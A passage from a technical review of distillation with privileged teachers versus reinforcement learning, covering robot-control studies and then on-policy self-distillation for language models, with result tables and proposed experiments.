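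Song and colleagues acknowledge that their noise was artificial and that they did not study tasks in which the agent must look for information. All three tasks also involve simulated locomotion. Motor noise changes more than the information available to the student. It pushes the robot into awkward poses, where a wrong action may have worse consequences, and it adds variety to the reinforcement learner's experience, which might reduce its search loss. It also affects which teacher is best to copy. At a noise level of 0.2, DAgger would probably have lost by less if it had copied one of the smoother teachers.

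### Sixteen tasks of varying difficulty

*When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, by Mu, Li and colleagues, covers a wider range of tasks. Eight use robot arms, for example to stack cubes or turn taps. Five involve balancing or moving a simulated body, and three use a robot hand with 24 joints. Each method had three training runs per task. Unlike MrQ, the reinforcement learner had a critic that saw the true state.

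Mu and colleagues called a task easy if reinforcement learning from the true state converged within four million steps, and hard otherwise. Distillation did markedly better than reinforcement learning from images on the hard tasks, and about the same or slightly worse on the easy ones. Its results also varied less between runs. The performance of reinforcement learning from images fluctuated on some tasks, and on one, turning a pen in the hand, it got worse after improving.

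The experiments did not vary the randomness of the dynamics, so something else must explain the difference between easy and hard tasks, most likely search loss. On the hard tasks, reinforcement learning worked well with a visible state but poorly with images, and Mu and colleagues suspect that noisy updates during exploration interfere with training the image network. Randomness alone is therefore a poor predictor of which method will do better.

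Both studies tested the running walker and the walking humanoid. Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did slightly better on most of the five body-control tasks, whereas DAgger matched or beat it in Song and colleagues' noise-free tests. The critic that saw the state could explain this difference, but the studies also used different learning algorithms.

Distillation's clearest advantage was time. On tasks both methods could solve, it needed about as many simulated steps as reinforcement learning, including the steps used to train the teacher. But the teacher's steps are much faster, because the simulator doesn't have to draw images and the developer doesn't have to train an image network. Distillation therefore finished sooner on most tasks, including most of the easy ones.

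Mu and colleagues recommend distillation when reinforcement learning from images fails, when the developer already has a policy that uses the state, or when computing time is the main concern. They recommend reinforcement learning when the simulator can't supply a compact state, when the task is known to be solvable from images, or when the developer wants to avoid two training stages. They concede that their boundary between easy and hard tasks isn't rigorous.

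Distillation also needs careful implementation. A version of DAgger that kept the data from all earlier rounds did significantly better than one that trained only on the latest episodes.

### Robots in 2026

Newer methods have reduced distillation's advantage in training time. *Squint* (2026), by Almuzairee and Christensen, trains a reinforcement learning system quickly by using low-resolution images and a small image network. After 15 minutes of training, the system succeeded 96.1% of the time on average in simulation, and it learned about as fast as an agent that saw the state. Students trained with DAgger ended with a lower success rate in simulation, and on a real robot Squint beat DAgger's success rate by 25%.

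Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, gave both methods the same student network and the same 150 GPU-hours. Their reinforcement learning system, DRIFT, uses an image network already trained on ordinary photographs and leaves it unchanged. This avoids the computation needed to update the network, which also has to process each image only once, although training may use the result four times. As in the study by Mu and colleagues, the critic sees the true state.

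They tested both methods on a robot arm that had to insert a peg with 2 mm of clearance, push a T-shaped block onto a target, or pick up a cube:

| Task | Reinforcement learning, simulation | Distillation, simulation | Reinforcement learning, real robot | Distillation, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert peg | 82.3% | 78.5% | 66.7% | 23.3% |
| Push block | 99.3% | 93.6% | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Pick up cube | 99.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |

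The methods differ by at most six percentage points in simulation but by more than 40 on two of the real tasks. The theory of hidden states can't easily explain this, because it assumes that the student will act in the environment it trained in, and here the environment changed. Marangola and colleagues simulated such changes by making objects up to four times heavier, moving the target beyond its usual range, shifting the camera image and pushing the gripper. The distilled students lost about 42% of their success rate, and DRIFT's students lost 14%. When four unfamiliar objects replaced the cube, the real robot succeeded 88.8% of the time with DRIFT and 50.0% with distillation.

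Chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the differences on the first two real tasks, where each policy had 30 trials. But each method's figure comes from one selected policy, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The distillation method also trained on the current student's episodes without keeping older ones. This version of DAgger did worse in Mu and colleagues' experiments. Keeping the student's early, clumsier episodes might have made the distilled policy more robust.

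Distilled students can transfer well to real robots. The robot arm of Boyalakuntla and colleagues succeeded about 90% of the time both in simulation and in reality, but its student received the positions of detected objects instead of raw images. On the peg task of Marangola and colleagues, changing the image network affected real performance more than changing the training method did. When they trained DRIFT with two other image networks, it still succeeded about 73% of the time in simulation, but only 3.3% and 10.0% of the time on the real robot.

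*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) also reports that the performance of distilled students levelled off below that of its own reinforcement learning method, which took a similar time to train. It concludes that distillation keeps up on moderately difficult tasks but falls behind on harder ones, which is the opposite of what Mu and colleagues advise. Both could be right for the algorithms they tested. A better reinforcement learning algorithm reduces the search loss but not the loss from imitating a given teacher, so reinforcement learning may come to do better on tasks where distillation once did.

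According to the same paper, the teacher may not always have the easier task. A walking robot's teacher often receives a map of the ground immediately around the robot, while a camera can see further ahead. Training a teacher on the map can therefore be harder than training a student directly on images.

The teacher's input matters for copying as well. In *End-to-end RL Improves Dexterous Grasping Policies* (2025), Singh, Van Wyk and colleagues distilled two kinds of teacher, one given each object's position and category and the other given depth images, into students that used a pair of colour cameras. The students of the depth-image teachers grasped more objects. Singh and colleagues explain that a teacher that relies on vision learns to keep its hand from hiding the object, which is a behaviour the student can use. This fits the idea of imitation cost, though the teachers also differed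 in that a depth image shows an object's shape directly and a category label does not.

Imitation from recordings alone still does poorly on difficult image tasks. For *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues recorded 80,000 episodes of a teacher that saw the state. The recording took about 24 GPU-hours. Their image-based student succeeded only about half the time in simulation, and they suggest adding DAgger or further reinforcement learning.

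### Copying first and then learning from reward

A developer can also start with distillation, which gives the student useful behaviour quickly, and then use reinforcement learning to reduce the performance lost to imitation. *GuideWalk* (2026), a system for walking humanoids, trains the initial policy with DAgger. It also trains the critic on the student's own episodes during this stage, so that the critic's estimates are already accurate when reinforcement learning begins.

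*LUCID* (2026), which teaches manipulation skills to robot hands, combines the two stages. The student learns from both reward and a penalty for departing from the teacher's action. The penalty's weight falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 rounds of training, so the teacher has most influence early on, when the student has learned little from reward.

In a small test on a real robot, *VE2VF* (2026) trained a student to plug in a connector without a camera, guided by a teacher that had one. Before further training on this connector, the student succeeded in five of ten attempts. Ten minutes of guided training raised this to ten out of ten, while ten minutes of reinforcement learning alone reduced it to zero. Preparing the teacher took another 20 minutes, but a competing method given 30 minutes improved only from six successes to seven. The student trained by reinforcement learning alone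 had the same sensors as the guided student, so it failed because training did not find a good policy, not because it lacked information.

The teacher's influence can also do lasting harm. Mammadov and colleagues tested COSIL, which trains a student on reward while holding it at a set distance from the teacher's actions. In their tasks, the teacher relied on facts the student couldn't see:

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
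|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

COSIL did far worse than reinforcement learning alone on all four tasks. In TunnelVision, for example, the student has to turn to see obstacles, but the teacher can solve the task without turning, so staying close to the teacher discourages the student from looking. Mammadov and colleagues used a single fixed setting for the distance between student and teacher, and a looser one might have done better. The result is still a reason to let the teacher's influence fade, at least when the student can learn from reward alone, which it could not do on the connector task.

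### How to isolate the effect of random dynamics

Motor noise makes a robot harder to control and also hides part of its state from the student. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the size of the noise the same and changing how much the student can find out about it. All students would need their past actions and a long memory, and the developer would train them by both methods under four conditions:

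| Noise added to the actions | Are the dynamics random? | Can the student find out the noise? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | There is none |
| One random offset, constant for the whole episode | No, once the offset counts as part of the state | Yes, gradually |
| New noise at every step, reported to the student one step later | Yes | Yes, almost at once |
| New noise at every step, not reported | Yes | Only as far as the images reveal it |

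If reinforcement learning does better because some uncertainty cannot be removed, its advantage should be large only in the last condition. If the advantage is just as large when the student learns what the noise was, something else must be causing it, such as the difficulty of controlling a noisy robot or a change in the reinforcement learner's search. The constant offset tests the role of memory. Longer windows should help DAgger more there than when the noise is new at every step, because each new image adds evidence about the same offset.

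With the three noise levels of Song and colleagues, this makes ten environments per robot, one without noise and nine with it. Running each of two methods five times in every environment would take 100 training runs per robot, and varying the window length would add more.

Two further measurements would show why a distilled student falls short. The first is the shortfall of a student that receives the true state, which comes only from errors of fitting and optimisation. The second is the return that the ordinary distilled student gains if the developer continues training it by reinforcement learning from observations. Copying failed to capture this return, so the gain is a lower bound on the imitation cost. A lack of improvement would be inconclusive, because reinforcement learning might have failed to find a better policy.

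## The same gap in language models taught with hidden context

In 2026, many researchers began training language models with a teacher that sees more than the student. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher and student are copies of the same model. The student sees only a question, while the teacher also sees a hint, such as a worked solution. The student writes an attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in that attempt, the teacher computes its own probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. As in DAgger, the student's own attempts determine where the teacher provides training targets.

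As in distillation for robots, the student gets feedback at every step. The method also needs no larger model as teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field (Robert and Qader, 2026), reports more than two hundred works that followed the first OPSD paper.

| Part of the problem | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Exact positions and speeds | The hint |
| History | Past observations and actions | The question and the text so far |
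| Action | A joint movement | The next token |
| Teacher | A policy that reads the state | The model with the hint |
| Student | A policy that reads the history | The same model without the hint |

The hint usually stays the same while the student writes, so the problem resembles the fixed hidden bit rather than the redrawn one. The student is uncertain because it lacks information, and no random transition renews that uncertainty. But the fixed bit's sensor gives a new reading at every step, while a student solving a maths problem receives nothing new except the text it generates. It can reduce its uncertainty by working through the problem or, if it has tools, by looking something up.

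Yang and colleagues call the part of the training loss that comes from the missing hint irreducible. For robots, that word meant an error that remains even for an unlimited student. In maths, the question usually determines the answer, so an unlimited student could work it out. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and apply their version of the result only to what the student fails to infer. Some ambiguity remains even for an unlimited student, because a question can have many valid written solutions and the student can't tell which one the teacher was given. The rest of the loss is irreducible only for this particular student, and a more capable one may be less uncertain.

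### Acting as if the hint were there

Yang and colleagues applied OPSD to a model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images. In one answer, the trained student wrote that "the reference solution says" no, although it had no reference solution. This contradicted its own calculation, and it started rechecking its work. They call this leakage, and it became more frequent throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The mismatch between teacher and student dropped briefly and then levelled off, whereas it fell steadily when the teacher was a separate model that was given only the question.

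Their explanation is that training uses one hint at a time. Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens, A and B, a probability of 50% each, and half of the hints that could accompany such a question favour A and half favour B. The student already matches the teacher's average, so the updates should cancel over all hints. But each update pushes towards A or B for one particular question. A large network can distinguish the questions, so it can lower its training loss by memorising which token went with which question, which doesn't help with new questions. Early in training, the useful part of the updates is large and hides this effect. Once the student is close to the teacher's average, the updates consist mostly of these question-specific pushes.

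If this account is right, leakage should occur whenever the hint affects the direction of an update. Yang and colleagues tested two narrower forms of copying. Leakage was greatest when they trained the student only towards the teacher's most likely token. It was smallest when they trained only on the student's own most likely token, but it still grew.

Phrases that refer to the hidden context may not be what harms performance. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, penalised such words, including "hint", and found that this made little difference to final performance.

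Missing information can't explain all the decline either. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave teachers different hints. Averaged over five models, with training attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.0 point whether the hint was the correct solution or the solution to an unrelated problem. The unrelated solution doesn't contain the answer to the problem being solved. Merely seeing a finished solution seems to change the teacher's writing style, and the student copies that too.

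### Training on attempts that go wrong

Hossain and colleagues measured where the hint makes a difference. They took attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, cut them off at points between 10% and 90% of their length, and let the model continue with different hints. From attempts that had failed, these shares of the continuations reached the correct answer:

| Hint | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
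|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 77% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% |
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% |

The smaller model, when continuing from attempts that had succeeded, reached the correct answer 99% of the time with the reference solution and 95% without a hint. The teacher's advantage is therefore concentrated on failed attempts, where its advice depends most on information the student can't see. About 72% of the smaller model's training attempts counted as failed, though most of these had only reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer.

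As OPSD training continued, the student became less certain. The entropy of its token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, rose from 0.40 to 0.70. Its attempts grew longer, and the share that reached a correct answer within the limit fell from 33% to 23%. We would expect this if the student were learning the average of teacher predictions it can't tell apart. However, the implementation also caps how much any single token can add to the loss. Hossain and colleagues prove that the cap removes the training signal towards the tokens whose probability the teacher would raise most, which could also have made the student drift.

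The student still improved on competition maths, where it could write much longer answers. The gain over the untrained model was 3.05 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues conclude that OPSD stops working as models grow, because a stronger student has less to learn from the hint. Their figures for a longer OPSD run with more problems weaken this conclusion, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% in that run, compared with 62.6% for the untrained model.

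Some of these gains may not come from the hint. The models can reason at length before answering, and Hossain and colleagues switched this mode off for the student and on for the teacher. Li, Xue and colleagues tested the same arrangement on models of the same three sizes. When they let the trained students reason at length, average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% after training with the full solution, and to 55.4% after training with no hint. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a teacher in a different mode.

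### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

In the bit-string example from *PAST*, the student chooses each bit by coin toss and succeeds if all the bits are equal. The teacher sees a hidden bit, which is the last bit of the student's completed attempt, and recommends that bit at every position. This teacher always succeeds, but copying it does not improve the student.

Consider a string of three bits, and the advice for the second bit when the first was a 1. Four attempts begin this way, all equally likely:

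| Student's attempt | Teacher's advice for the second bit |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 |

The student has seen only the first 1, and given that, the advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already chooses each with equal probability. The same holds at every position, so the loss stays at ln 2 per bit.

After a first 1, the student could learn from rewards that it should write another 1, which it cannot learn from the advice. Writing 1 gives it a 50% chance of success, writing 0 gives it no chance, and tossing a coin gives it a 25% chance. Advice to write 1 therefore raises the student's chance of success by 25 percentage points and advice to write 0 lowers it by 25, so the advice is worth nothing on average. *PAST* proves a general version of this calculation. For any teacher, copying preserves the average value of the advice, if value is measured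 by how well the student would do by continuing alone afterwards. A teacher that always succeeds can still give advice that is worth nothing on average, because its own success depends on having the hint at every later step.

### A teacher that never needs to look

Unlike the student in the bit-string example, the student in *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can look up information it lacks. It answers questions about small details in large images, such as the lettering on a distant sign, and has a zoom tool. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant region. That region fills 68% of the teacher's visual input, compared with about 1% of the student's. The crop alone raises the untrained model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%.

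Because the teacher already has the crop, it answers immediately and never demonstrates zooming. The students learned to answer as confidently as the teacher without being given the crop. The untrained model used its zoom tool on every question, but after training with four published methods of this kind, students used it on between 7% and 59% of questions. They also answered "yes" to false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the untrained model.

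The students could still find the right region when Dai and colleagues forced them to zoom, so training had made them choose to zoom less often without removing their ability to do it. A more elaborate version of the teacher's target reduced zoom use further, to 13%, compared with 48% for plain copying of the crop teacher.

This is the tiger-door problem with almost no information cost, because the crop comes from the student's own image and one well-aimed zoom reproduces the teacher's view. Dai and colleagues' method, LEAP, therefore trains three decisions separately:

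- **Where to look.** The student earns a reward for how closely its zoomed region overlaps the region used to make the teacher's crop.
- **When to look.** The student answers several times without zooming. Training makes zooming more likely on the questions where it fails unusually often.
- **What to answer.** The student copies the teacher, as before.

The resulting student kept 87% of the untrained model's zoom calls and accepted fewer false claims than students trained with the four earlier methods. Compared with plain copying of the crop teacher, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 5.49 percentage points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.49 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter one. The remedy requires a label for the right region, which a developer already has if the training method uses crops, but a text-only maths problem has no such region.

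### Letting reward decide the direction

Yang and colleagues also add a reward, but use the teacher in a more limited way. Their method, RLSD, builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes the tokens of the better-scoring ones more likely, giving every token in an answer the same credit. RLSD instead gives more credit to tokens in a correct answer if the hint makes them more probable, and more blame to tokens in a wrong answer if the hint makes them less probable.

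Suppose a token in a correct answer has probability 0.5 without the hint and 0.6 with it. The ratio is 1.2, so the token's credit can rise by up to 20%. If the answer was wrong, the ratio is inverted and the token's blame falls by about 17%, but the hint can never turn blame into credit. Yang and colleagues limit the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, mix it half and half with ordinary GRPO at the start, and phase it out over the first 50 of 200 steps. The teacher therefore changes a token's credit by at most 10%, and only early in training. The gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small change, and their results table doesn't include the spread across training runs.

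*PAST* uses reward to improve the teacher. When the student fails, the teacher is trained to reach a correct answer from the hint and the failed attempt, with a penalty for departing too far from the student. When the student succeeds, the teacher learns to leave its behaviour alone. Neither part improved accuracy much by itself. Showing an untrained teacher the student's attempt raised average accuracy by 0.6 points over OPSD, and training the teacher without the attempt raised it by 0.1. Together they raised it by 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 8.3. With a 4-billion-parameter model, a single run gained only 0.8 points over the untrained model.

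Hossain and colleagues' method, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem and trains the student to copy the teacher only along the shortest correct one. The teacher usually sees one of the student's failed attempts in place of a solution. OASIS needs only final answers, but it generates about 16 times as many tokens as OPSD.

| What reward or correctness does | Copying alone | With the change | GRPO |
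|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the direction of updates (RLSD, 8 billion parameters) | 52.5% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Trains the teacher (*PAST*, 1.7 billion) | 42.8% | 48.4% | 40.5% |
| Selects attempts to copy (OASIS, 8 billion) | 62.8% | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| Trains the zoom tool (LEAP, 4 billion) | 76.8% | 82.2% | 71.7% |

The rows use different models and tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Copying alone clearly beat GRPO in two rows, so hidden context can be worth using even when it leaves a gap. The OASIS row uses the shorter OPSD run, and OASIS's advantage over the longer run was about one point.

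### Training both roles together

Penaloza and colleagues studied agents that must complete tasks in many steps by calling tools, such as planning a trip or handling a shop's customer requests. Their hints came from the successful actions of a much larger model, without its reasoning. Their method, π-Distill, trains a single network in both roles on the weighted sum

α · (teacher's objective) + (1 − α) · (student's objective)

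The teacher's objective is its reward minus a penalty for departing from the student, much as in student-informed training for robots. The student learns from the teacher's attempts, weighted by their reward. When α = 1, only the teacher is trained directly, but the student still changes because the two share all their parameters.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Trip planning | Shop requests |
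|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitating the larger model's actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Student rewarded, with a penalty for departing from the teacher | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1% | 29.7% |

On trip planning, the best student nearly matched the larger model, which scored 45.0%. As in the combination lock, hidden context helps because a small model rarely completes such a task by chance, so reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from, and the hint supplies them. The student can also look up much of what the hint contains. For example, if the hint shows the larger model fetching a customer's order, the student can learn to fetch the next customer's order with the same tool.

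Penaloza and colleagues compared three kinds of hint: the full tool calls, the tool names without their inputs, and a summary written by the model. More detailed hints generally moved the teacher further from the student, and π-Distill's results tended to get worse as that distance grew. A very small distance caused a different failure. On the shop task, when only the teacher was trained and the hint gave only tool names, the teacher learned to ignore the hint, became almost identical to the student, and did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Some hints also made the untrained model worse at planning trips, until the teacher learned to use them during training. Training the teacher and student equally was safest, coming last in only one of 16 comparisons.

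### Giving away less

A developer can also shorten the hint. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses two teachers, one that sees the first half of the solution and one that sees all of it. The student copies a mixture:

log q = log q_half + λ · (log q_full − log q_half) − constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the half-solution teacher gives the first a probability of 20% and the full-solution teacher 80%. With λ = 0.6, the target is about 57%. This target moves the student towards the solution without training it to write as though it had already read the ending. Compared with copying the full-solution teacher, training on the mixed target reduced leakage events by 21.7% and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points across tests in maths, code, science and medicine.

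Part of the benefit may come from better advice, since longer hints did not improve the teacher in Zhang's tests. When solutions were under 128 tokens, the full-solution teacher got the correct answer at least once in four tries on 90% of problems. When solutions were 768 to 1,024 tokens, it did so on 9%, even though it had been shown the answer.

### Which hints helped

Robert and Qader conclude from the robotics literature that hidden context helps if the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have when deployed, and does harm otherwise. They count *Learning by cheating* as a success of this kind, because a camera image shows most of what the driving teacher's map contained. For language models, they cite an experiment in which the hint was feedback from running the student's code, such as an error message. That student solved 48.8% of programming problems, compared with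 41.2% for GRPO. In another experiment, where the teacher was a stronger model rather than a copy of the student, giving the teacher step-by-step hints raised the student's score from 63.0 to 71.3, while giving it only the final answer lowered the score to 59.5. They also report relative losses of up to 17% when teachers with full solutions trained models that reason at length.

The rule fits the zoom tool and the tool-calling agents well, but it is less useful for maths, where being able to reconstruct a solution is a matter of degree. It also doesn't explain one of Li, Xue and colleagues' results. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a teacher that saw only the final answer, on problems whose answers were whole numbers. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher saw correct answers and to between 40.8% and 42.2% when it saw wrong ones, so the improvement didn't come from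 learning the content of the hint.

Low compute use may be the strongest argument for hidden context in such cases. In a separate comparison on maths, Li, Xue and colleagues trained the same model for 50 steps with each method. OPSD reached 38.0% with 0.66 hours of GPU time, while GRPO reached 37.1% with 114 hours. An 8-billion-parameter model got worse with both methods, falling from 64.1% to 60.8% with OPSD and to 63.4% with GRPO. OPSD was also riskier on models that had not finished their usual training. A 4-billion-parameter model that had just learned from worked solutions dropped from 34.7% to 2.0%, and its answers became so long and disordered that only 3% were in the required format.
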